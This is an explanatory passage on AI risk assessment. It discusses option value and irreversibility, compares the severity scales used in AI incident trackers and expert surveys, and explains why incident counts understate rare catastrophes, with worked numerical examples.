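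Rollback is worth 100 − 40 = 60 lives, which is the 20% chance that the model is unsafe times the 300 deaths that a shutdown would prevent in the second year. It has this value only because the developer will learn something that could change its mind. If nobody could ever find out whether the model was safe, the developer would have no reason to shut it down, since on average it saves 20 more lives a year than it takes. Releasing it now would then be worth 40 lives with or without rollback.

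### Sunstein's two kinds of irreversibility

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turned the economists' argument into a rule for regulators. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should preserve the option to prevent it later, for example by spending money or taking an early precaution.

Sunstein's rule for catastrophes is separate from his rule for irreversible harms. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The rule also rests on the difference between risks with known probabilities and dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. These reasons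 would apply to a terrible harm even if most of it were reversible. Human extinction falls under both rules, and is the most extreme case of irreversibility because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) distinguishes two meanings of irreversible loss. The first, from economics, is the loss of flexibility. The second, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. If tigers die out, neither money nor another species can replace them. Sunstein doesn't think this makes tigers infinitely valuable, since people trade unique things against ordinary ones all the time. He also says that lost flexibility can justify paying a premium, but that uniqueness doesn't imply any particular policy.

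Uniqueness mainly makes the total harm hard to measure. Suppose an AI system erases the only recordings of a language's last speakers, and an insurer values the tapes at $10,000. Doubling that figure because the loss is permanent would not better describe what the speakers' grandchildren have lost, so it would be more useful for the assessor to say what was on the tapes.

Sunstein also notes that "irreversible" often just means "serious". Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill because death is a greater harm than illness. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but people don't propose special precautions against it because the harm is small.

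### Is every act irreversible?

One objection is that everything we do is irreversible in some respect, because time runs only one way. Sunstein's example is a couple who go on holiday to Greece in July and can never spend that July anywhere else. If the word applies to every act, a regulator can't use it to decide which acts need special care.

Sunstein replies that environmentalists mean only large changes for the worse that are permanent or nearly so. The option argument supports a more precise reply: losing a choice matters more when someone is more likely to learn something that makes them want it back, and when more would then be at stake. The couple are unlikely to learn anything in August that makes them badly regret losing July, but the developer that publishes its weights could learn that it has released a tool that helps poisoners.

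Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, points out that some effects fade if we stop sustaining them, while others go away only if we work to reverse them. In the example, let r be the share of the second year's harm that the developer can expect to prevent by rolling back. Releasing now is then worth

40 + 60r

lives, against 80 for waiting. The developer should release now only if r is more than two-thirds.

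The value of r depends on people as well as technology. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about an American law that requires officials to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought a late study was a real danger because officials are less likely to abandon a project once they have built it. A developer with paying customers may be just as reluctant to withdraw a model. If there's only a 50% chance that the developer would shut down an unsafe model, r is 0.5 and releasing now is worth 70 lives. Waiting is then better, even though the developer could switch the model off at any time.

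### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause permanent harm. If the medicine model is safe, 100 patients it would have saved will die during a year of tests. Sunstein makes the same point about climate change. Governments that cut emissions spend money they can't recover, and they may come to depend more on nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks. He says regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He adds that the people who pay to keep an option open may be those who can least afford it.

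The option argument can accommodate all of this if the assessor counts the losses on both sides. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that an investor should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. For the published model, a year's delay forgoes 80 saved lives on average but avoids 60 deaths, a net loss of 20 lives. The information is worth 60 lives because it prevents the deaths an unsafe model would cause in the second year, so the developer should wait. If a safe model would save 200 lives a year instead of 100, the net loss from delay would be 100 lives and the information would still be worth 60, so the developer should publish at once.

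The result changes if an assessor gives extra weight to irreversible harm on only one side. Suppose a regulator counts each death the model causes twice, because death is irreversible, but counts the deaths of patients who go without new medicines only once. Releasing the model with rollback then scores 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 600 = 40, and waiting scores 80. The regulator would choose to wait, which saves 20 fewer lives on average than releasing the model.

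Sometimes the harm from delay matters most. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for better evidence about how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be better if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting now is better if the damage done during the delay is irreversible enough.

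### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting has option value only if it brings information. If the medicine model's dangers would never show up in tests, the developer would know no more after a year than it does now. Publishing then would be worth only 20 lives, half as much as publishing now.

Real tests are usually in between. Suppose the tests give the right answer with probability a, whether the model is safe or not, and the developer follows the result. Waiting is then worth 80a − 60(1 − a) lives, which is more than the 40 from publishing now only if the tests are right more than about 71% of the time. "We should wait until we know more" is therefore a weak argument unless someone can say what the tests will be and how reliable they are.

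Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when people can learn only by taking the irreversible step, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Some faults in AI systems may be like this, because they appear only after millions of people have used the system in ways no tester thought of.

There is often a smaller step that teaches something and can still be reversed. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own use of the technology, while a company that runs a limited pilot learns this at a limited cost. The medicine developer could offer its model to a tenth of the users on its own servers for a year, and publish the weights only if the trial went well. Assuming the trial would reveal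 any danger, this plan would be worth 0.8 × (10 + 100) − 0.2 × 30 = 82 lives on average. Offering the model to everyone on those servers would be worth 100 on average, but an unsafe model would then kill 300 people in the first year instead of 30.

### Counting permanence twice

Adding a few points to a severity scale for irreversibility can count the same harm twice. The OECD chapter quotes Freeman and colleagues, who warn against adding quasi-option value to a cost-benefit calculation as a separate quantity. Quasi-option value is the benefit of deciding in a better way, and it appears only when someone compares two strategies. The medicine developer has already included the second-year deaths in the 40 lives for publishing now. If it subtracted another 60 because publication is irreversible, it would count those deaths twice.

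There is no standard amount to add for irreversibility. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known) justified preserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations such as the forests' value to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people what they would pay to improve the water in an Iowa lake. The cost of committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay on average.

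Double counting is easy to miss when a scheme adds up scores. Suppose one fault causes the mild hearing loss in 100 people and another causes the four-year illness in 100 people. The total harm is 200 healthy years in each case. An assessor scores each fault from 1 (mildest) to 4 (worst) on four factors:

| Factor | Permanent hearing loss | Four-year illness |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
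| Duration | 4 | 2 |
| Irreversibility | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

Without the row for irreversibility, both faults score 7, which is right for harms of equal size. Adding that row puts the hearing loss three points ahead. But the hearing loss already had the top score for duration because nobody can restore the hearing, so the assessor has counted the same fact twice.

The overlap is easy to miss because people often treat the two ideas as one. In a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court described environmental injury as often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". A team that averages its HUDERIA ratings could count permanence twice, once under "scope" and once under reversibility.

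Separate scores for duration and reversibility make sense if they record different facts. A false note in someone's file, for example, is long-lasting but easy to delete. An assessor needs both facts to estimate how long the harm will last. If there is a 75% chance that a clerk deletes the note after a year, and otherwise it stays for 40, the expected duration is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 40, or about 11 years. The assessor can count that figure once in the total and add no further points for reversibility.

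A separate score for reversibility is also useful if it determines what to do next instead of adding to the total. The United Nations rule about harms that would become irremediable if action were delayed works this way. A regulator choosing between two releases of equal expected harm also has reason to prefer the one it can reverse, provided it expects to learn something. Once a harm has happened and nobody can change its course, there are no options left to preserve, so its actual severity is just the total harm. The hearing loss and the illness should therefore get the same grade.

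## How do AI severity scales compare deaths, money and lost rights?

The permanent hearing loss and the four-year illness could be compared because both take away healthy years of life. Other harms have no common unit. Suppose one AI fault kills three people, another costs a bank $50 million, and a third helps a government stop its opponents' supporters from voting. To put all three on one severity scale, someone has to decide which sums of money and which political events belong in the same class as a given number of deaths.

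### How the five-class scale began

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework for describing AI harms. It left the severity and spread of harm to future versions. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took ten kinds of harm from CSET's taxonomy and added severity classes with numerical criteria. He wanted to grade everything in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, without a person having to read every report.

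The program described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) sends each incident to a language model twice. The first time, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and sorts the incident by type of risk. The second time, it receives only structured information about the harms and rates the severity of each kind of harm. Mylius kept the reports' commentary out of this second step because it had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so that a person can trace mistakes.

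In preliminary spot checks, severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two classes for about 20% of incidents, and by more for a few. They differed more often for harms defined in words than for harms defined in numbers. A two-class error can be large, such as the difference between interfering in an election and an authoritarian takeover in the version of the scale below.

The results appear on the AI Incident Tracker website. Its *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories, including new ones for psychological harm, "epistemic harm" (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker still rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

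Mylius intended the scores in each category to show only how severe a harm is compared with others of its kind. He does not claim that a 4 in one category is as bad as a 4 in another.

### The scale in the Delphi survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the scale for a purpose that does require the categories to match. They ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity classes, according to how much harm they expected over five years. They gave one set of percentages for all ten kinds of harm together. These are the anchors for four of the ten:

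| Severity class | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | A contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
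| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4, Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Democratic institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

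The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and human rights. The environmental column uses reversibility, much as the American military standard does. Class 1 includes minor, reversible damage, and class 4 includes the extinction of a species. An earlier version of the AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident above class 1 for direct environmental damage.

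If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest class across the columns, according to an online dashboard from MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the survey.

Suppose an AI system that runs a country's power grid fails for two days. Sixty people die, businesses lose $8 billion, and one town has to postpone a local election. The deaths are in class 3, the financial loss is in class 4, and the postponed election is probably in class 1. The failure as a whole is in class 4, the highest of the three, and would be even if nobody had died.

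### Wide classes and missing amounts

Class 4 (Severe) has no stated minimum for deaths, but class 3 ends at 99, so class 4 must run from 100 deaths to 1 million. It therefore includes both a plane crash that kills 300 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000. The upper limit for deaths is 10,000 times the lower one, while the upper financial limit is only 100 times the lower one.

Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no class. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and give a loss of $50 billion as an example. At first they had Catastrophic begin at $10 billion, where Severe ends. Six experts who tested a draft found this too low, and some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of Severe where it was. They decided against adding a class because it would make the survey more tiring without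 making it much more precise. They could have closed the gap without another class by extending Severe to $100 billion.

At least one expert's estimate falls in the gap. This expert thought practical measures would struggle to keep the harm from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over the survey's five years, that comes to $100 billion, where the Catastrophic class begins. The harm's class therefore depends on whether we count one year or all five.

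The same problem arises between the tracker and the survey, because the tracker grades single incidents and the survey covers everything a risk does in five years. If five million scams each cost the victim $20,000, every one is Minor on its own, but together they cost $100 billion, which is Catastrophic.

The human rights column has a similar gap. Class 3 covers major violations that affect thousands of people, and class 4 covers those that affect hundreds of thousands or more. If an AI system wrongly took the vote away from 50,000 people, an expert would have to choose between the two classes.

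### Six classes from a formula

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace the chains of events through which an AI system could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. The severity scale has six classes, called "Harm Severity Levels". Wisakanto and colleagues first defined the classes in deaths, then converted the deaths into amounts of other harms. Unlike Mylius, they intend the harms in each class to be equally bad.

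The limits come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. If F₈ is the eighth number in the sequence, which is 21, then

upper limit of class n = F₈ × F₉ × … × Fₙ₊₇

rounded to a convenient figure. Each class begins where the one below it ends.

| Class | Calculation | Upper limit in deaths | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
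| 1 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 × 34 | 714 | 700 |
| 3 | 714 × 55 | 39,270 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 39,270 × 89 | 3,495,030 | 3.5 million |
| 5 | 3,495,030 × 144 | 503,284,320 | 500 million |
| 6 | 503,284,320 × 233 | about 117 billion | Not used |

Each class is wider than the one before because the formula multiplies by a larger number each time. Class 1 covers a factor of 20 and class 5 a factor of about 143. Wisakanto and colleagues say this reflects how AI harms can spread through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. That explains why the classes widen, but not why the formula uses Fibonacci numbers. They also say they chose the starting point to give practical values. If they had started one number earlier, with 13, the top class would begin at about 45 million deaths instead of 500 million.

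Class 6 has no stated upper limit. The formula would put the limit at 117 billion deaths, more than 14 times the number of people alive, so in practice the class runs from 500 million deaths to about 8 billion. That is a factor of 16, which makes it the narrowest class in terms of deaths. The top class in the Delphi survey covers a factor of about 8,000.

Here are the minimum values for each class, with one of the examples that Wisakanto and colleagues give:

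| Severity class | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for at least a year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3, Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5, Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
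| 6, Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

Two of these figures look like misprints. In classes 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage is $10 million for each death. At that rate, class 4 should begin at $400 billion, not $40 billion. The jobs column has about 300 people out of work for each death, which would give roughly 1 billion people in class 5. The table has 15,000, which is fewer than in class 3 and would mean that a company whose software put 15,000 people out of work for a year had caused harm in the same class as the Second World War.

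An assessor would probably notice the error in the jobs column, but the one in the money column is easier to miss. The $50 billion loss that has no class in the Delphi survey is in class 4 here if the printed threshold is right, and in class 3 if it should be $400 billion.

### From severity class to risk grade

Assessors combine the severity class with one of nine likelihood levels, numbered from 0 to 8. Each level except 0 covers a factor of ten. To estimate a likelihood, they break the scenario into steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can help design a dangerous virus, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it within the assessment period, and a 1% chance that the misuse kills at least 3.5 million people. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is likelihood level 5. As with the vehicle fires, assessors must estimate the likelihood of the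 specific outcome they are grading.

A risk matrix then gives a grade from 0 to 9, which Wisakanto and colleagues call a "risk level":

| Likelihood level | Lowest probability | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
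| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The virus scenario is in class 5 at likelihood level 5, so its grade is 6.

This matrix avoids one of MIL-STD-882E's reversed rankings. It assigns grade 0 to one death at a probability of 2 in a million, and grade 3 to a million deaths at a probability of 0.9 in a million.

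Some scenarios with fewer expected deaths still get a higher grade. A scenario at the lower limits of class 5 and likelihood level 5 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 3.5 million people, or 350 expected deaths, and its grade is 6. A scenario at the lower limits of class 3 and likelihood level 8 has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 700 people, or 70 expected deaths, but its grade is 7.

This is the largest reversal if we compare every pair of cells in the table at their lower limits. A few others are smaller, and all of them are between neighbouring grades. Reversals can be much larger for risks above those limits. For example, the virus scenario's cell has a grade of 6 throughout, but it extends to almost 500,000 expected deaths (a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 of killing just under 500 million people).

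Reversals are hard to avoid because the matrix has only ten grades, while expected deaths at the lower limits span nearly 16 factors of ten, from one hundred-millionth of a death to 50 million deaths. The likelihood steps are also all equal, but the severity steps get wider, so moving up one class sometimes adds one grade and sometimes two.

The probability levels also leave a gap between level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million, and level 0, which begins at 1 in a trillion and always gives grade 0. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone falls in this gap. It amounts to about eight expected deaths, but an assessor could give it grade 6 by rounding up to level 1 or grade 0 by rounding down to level 0.

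Wisakanto and colleagues favour caution when estimates or grades differ. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. When several scenarios concern the same aspect of a system, the workbook reports the highest grade. This stops mild scenarios from hiding a severe one, but ten scenarios with grade 6 produce the same result as a single one.

### What exchange rates do the anchors imply?

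If a severity class starts at both a number of deaths and a sum of money, it implies an exchange rate between them, equal to the money divided by the deaths.

| Scale | Class | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million |
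| Wisakanto and colleagues | 4, as printed | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Both AI scales equate a death with the least money in their top class. Wisakanto and colleagues don't explain why their figure falls, but they may have had no choice, because at $10 million per death, class 6 would begin at $5,000 trillion, far more than everything people own is worth. In the Delphi scale, Catastrophic would begin at $1 trillion if the rate stayed at $1 million per death. The draft threshold was $10 billion, which implied only $10,000 per death. The team raised it only to find a sensible threshold for financial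 losses, but this also made the implied value of a life ten times higher.

These figures come from the thresholds of severity classes. They aren't prices put on a life, because two harms in the same class don't have to be equally bad. MIL-STD-882E ranks a death above any loss of less than $10 million and never ranks a loss of money above a death, so $10 million is only the minimum implied value of a life.

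With more classes, a scale can set both a minimum and a maximum for the dollar value of a death. In the Delphi scale, 100 deaths are Severe and a loss of $99 million is only Substantial. If we consider deaths and money separately and assume that each death counts equally, a death must be worse than losing $990,000. But a loss of $100 billion is Catastrophic, while 900,000 deaths are only Severe, which implies that a death is less bad than losing about $111,000, so no single dollar value per death is consistent with both rankings.

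One possible defense of the scale is that very large financial losses do disproportionate damage. When an economy collapses, people lose their homes and medical care, and some die. The anchor does include economic collapse, but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A country that lost 900,000 people would also suffer harm beyond the deaths themselves.

The rule about using the highest class solves part of the problem, since an event that killed 900,000 people in a rich country would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion, which would make it Catastrophic. But if each death in a very poor country cost $10,000 in care and lost earnings, the total would be $9 billion, and the event would stay in Severe. The same number of deaths could therefore get a lower grade because the victims were poor.

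Wisakanto and colleagues' scale is more consistent. The order of classes 1 to 5 fits a value of about $10 million per death, if the class 4 threshold is meant to be $400 billion. The top class doesn't fit, because the scale ranks a loss of $400 trillion as worse than 499 million deaths, which implies that a death is less bad than losing about $800,000.

### Harms with no natural unit

Unlike deaths and dollars, democratic norms have no unit, so the table's column for them contains only descriptions, and nobody can calculate how much worse one class is than the next. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The table puts systematic voter suppression in the same class as 1 to 99 deaths, but they don't claim to have derived this equivalence. They needed a scale that covered many kinds of harm, and used the best one they could find.

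Some of the resulting comparisons are hard to defend. Interference in a national election is Minor, so it ranks below both a single death and a $2 million theft. A leak of data on just over a million people is Severe, so it ranks above 99 deaths. Counting the people affected doesn't help much, because it measures breadth and not intensity. A leaked email address counts the same as a leaked psychiatric record, since both are identifiable data.

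The same event can also fall into different classes in different columns. Suppose a general uses AI to seize power in one country and then to watch all its residents. This is an authoritarian takeover in the democratic norms column, which is Severe, but it could also be a total surveillance state in the privacy column, which is Catastrophic. Because experts use the highest class, the loss of privacy would determine the grade, although most people would probably consider the takeover the greater harm.

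Saeri and colleagues doubt that their anchors are equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If so, the top class starts at a harm 100 times greater in one column than in another. Even 100 million may be too low for people who, like Ord, count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

This makes the survey's answers harder to interpret. If two experts both give a risk a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, one may be thinking of a million deaths and the other of a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easier to measure, and that small changes to the anchors could move the estimated chance of catastrophe for some risks above or below 10%. The expert who estimated the harm from discrimination did so in lives and dollars, although the scale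 has a separate column for unequal treatment.

Even deaths are hard to count without agreement on what to compare them with. Another expert in the survey described a formula that overestimates how well some groups of patients' kidneys work, which makes those patients less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested that this might kill dozens to hundreds of people a year, but added that the likely alternative could be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. The anchors don't specify whether an assessor should count all of these deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented.

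The survey included the welfare of AI systems as a risk, but the scale has no column for harm to AI systems or to animals. Experts were supposed to adapt the human rights column, and several found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results for this risk out of their main figures and cautioned that the low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant.

Wisakanto and colleagues' table has no column for democracy, privacy or human rights. The closest column is social disruption, which puts large protests in class 1 and riots in several cities in class 2. An assessor who relied on it could give a rigged election a higher grade if people protested than if they were too frightened to. Elsewhere, the paper includes "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" in an example of a class 5 harm, which would place it alongside at least 3.5 million deaths. But an assessor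 can't use that example to grade milder forms of oppression.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi survey to agree on the anchors. Its organisers could ask people whether they would rather prevent a certain number of deaths or a certain kind of takeover. This would at least make the comparisons explicit, but the answers would depend on who took part. People who have lived under a dictatorship might choose differently from people who haven't.

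The alternative is to rate each kind of harm separately, as Mylius's program does for each incident. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook does this in part by also reporting results for six areas of society, including governance and public health. A government that could prevent only one of two disasters would then see that one threatens its elections and the other its hospitals, but it would have to decide for itself which is worse.

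## Why does counting incidents understate rare catastrophes?

A government that can prevent only one of two disasters needs to know how likely each one is, as well as how bad it would be. The record of past AI incidents is a poor guide to the likelihood of disasters so rare that it may not contain any, even though they could do most of the harm in the long run. Car insurers can rely on past crashes because crashes are so common that the totals vary little from year to year.

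### What incident counts contain

Editors of the AI Incident Database number each incident when they add it. According to Atherton (2026), they added 148 between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. Many of these incidents weren't recent, because the editors had been working through older reports, including a large group from Kosovo. A plot of incidents by date of entry would therefore show a spike in Kosovo that reflects when the editors added the reports rather than when the harm occurred.

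The total also depends on the counting rule. The OECD's monitor, which finds incidents in news articles and includes hazards as well as harms, lists about 18,935, nearly twelve times as many as the database. Both counts are far from complete, since most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency.

Reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024 (Booth 2026, TIME magazine). AI may be doing more harm, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. Probably all three are true, but we can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

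Some harms are much easier to report than others. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A reporter can show readers a fake video of a politician, but it is harder to report on a hiring program that turned away slightly too many older applicants, because the applicants may never find out.

Severity scores in the AI Incident Tracker show some movement towards worse harm. Incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to its page *High Severity Multiple Categories*. The tracker also recorded fewer "negligible" scores for toxic content each year over seven years. But these trends cover only incidents that people noticed and reported, and a rise in moderately bad incidents doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

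Rating errors matter most in the rarest classes. The tracker has about 1,600 incidents, so if its language model mistakenly put one ordinary incident in 400 into the top class, the count would include about four false catastrophes when the true number might be zero. The same error rate would hardly change the count for a class with 500 incidents.

Human extinction is a special case, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks an incident database will find no human extinction there, whether the danger was tiny or people were very lucky.

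### What AI Harmonics gives a harm that has never happened

Some researchers rank harms directly from incident frequencies. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, an open repository of controversies about AI and algorithms. Each annotation links an incident to a category of harm and a group that suffered it. Experts made the annotations over four weeks in 2024. Vei and colleagues wanted a method that needs only an order of severity, since people often agree that one harm is worse than another but not on how much worse.

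They put nine groups in order, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). The order is only for illustration, and a user can replace it. For each category of harm, they then calculate how often each group appears:

share of a group = annotations in the category that involve the group ÷ all annotations in the category

They plot these shares as a curve and take the area under it. With nine groups, the area works out as

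score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

so scores run from 0.06 to 0.94, and a higher score means a higher priority.

| Category | Score | Lowest and highest score under any order of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

These ranks describe who was harmed but don't measure how severe the harm was. An annotation would have rank 1 if a robot killed an artist, but rank 9 if a chatbot gave the general public the wrong date for a public holiday.

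If a harm that has never happened, such as a pandemic that someone designs with AI, had its own category, that category would have no annotations. Every group's share would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the category would drop out of the ranking rather than get a low score. Something similar happened to the environment, which Vei and colleagues left out of their list of affected groups because it was missing from the annotation data.

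If the pandemic happened and an annotator entered it once, under the general public, that missing category would go from no score to 0.94, above political harm. If the annotator filed it under physical harm instead, and that category already had 50 annotations, its score would rise only from 0.730 to 0.734, even if the pandemic had killed more people than all the other incidents combined.

Vei and colleagues tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups in the order up to five times, and the rankings stayed almost the same (correlations of 0.97 or more). They also deleted annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places even with 80% of annotations removed. This is good evidence that the ranking of recorded harms doesn't depend on a few entries. But these tests can't detect events missing from the record, because they use only the entries already in it.

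The annotators could mark a harm as "potential" rather than "actual", but the score doesn't use this label, and even a potential harm must be attached to a recorded incident. The method may suit a regulator who wants to know which groups appear in complaints about each kind of harm, but it can't be used to estimate the chance or size of a catastrophe.

### How much do quiet years prove?

A clean record is evidence of safety, and we can calculate how strong it is. Suppose that catastrophes of some kind happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability of none in T years is

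P(none) = e^(−rT)

We can rule out a rate, with 95% confidence, if it would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the highest rate that T quiet years leave open is about

r = 3 / T

| Quiet years | Highest yearly rate left open | Chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 26% |
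| 100 | 0.03 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1.5% |

After five years without a catastrophe, the record alone can't rule out a danger that would almost certainly cause one in the next five. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without one.

The figure of 0.6 is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate. Most people would have other reasons to think the rate is much lower, and that belief has to rest on those reasons, because five years without a catastrophe rule out so little.

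The formula also assumes a constant rate, which makes a quiet record look more reassuring than it is if the technology is becoming more dangerous. Suppose the danger doubles each year as AI systems become more capable. Adding up the last five years, with the latest year counted as 1, gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 1.94. The five quiet years then count as fewer than two years at the current level of danger, and the highest current rate consistent with the record is about 1.5 a year instead of 0.6.

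Developers can limit the possible rate of failure much more tightly when they have many similar trials. If a model gives no dangerous answer in a million test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million per conversation. If users hold 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 dangerous answers daily. The tests are also of little use for estimating the risk of a disaster that requires an ability the model doesn't have yet.

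### When a few events do most of the harm

Small incidents can still provide evidence about large ones if the sizes follow a regular pattern. One common pattern is a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x is

P(harm > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

where m is the smallest event counted and the exponent a sets how quickly larger events become rarer. The sloping limits on an F-N curve have the same form. With an exponent of 1.5, events at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer. With an exponent of 1.1, they are only about 13 times rarer.

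If a is above 1, the average harm per event is am / (a − 1). To find how much of it comes from the worst events, take the fraction p of events above some threshold. The threshold is m × p^(−1/a), and adding up the harm beyond it gives a share of

share = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Exponent a | Share of all harm from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
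| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |

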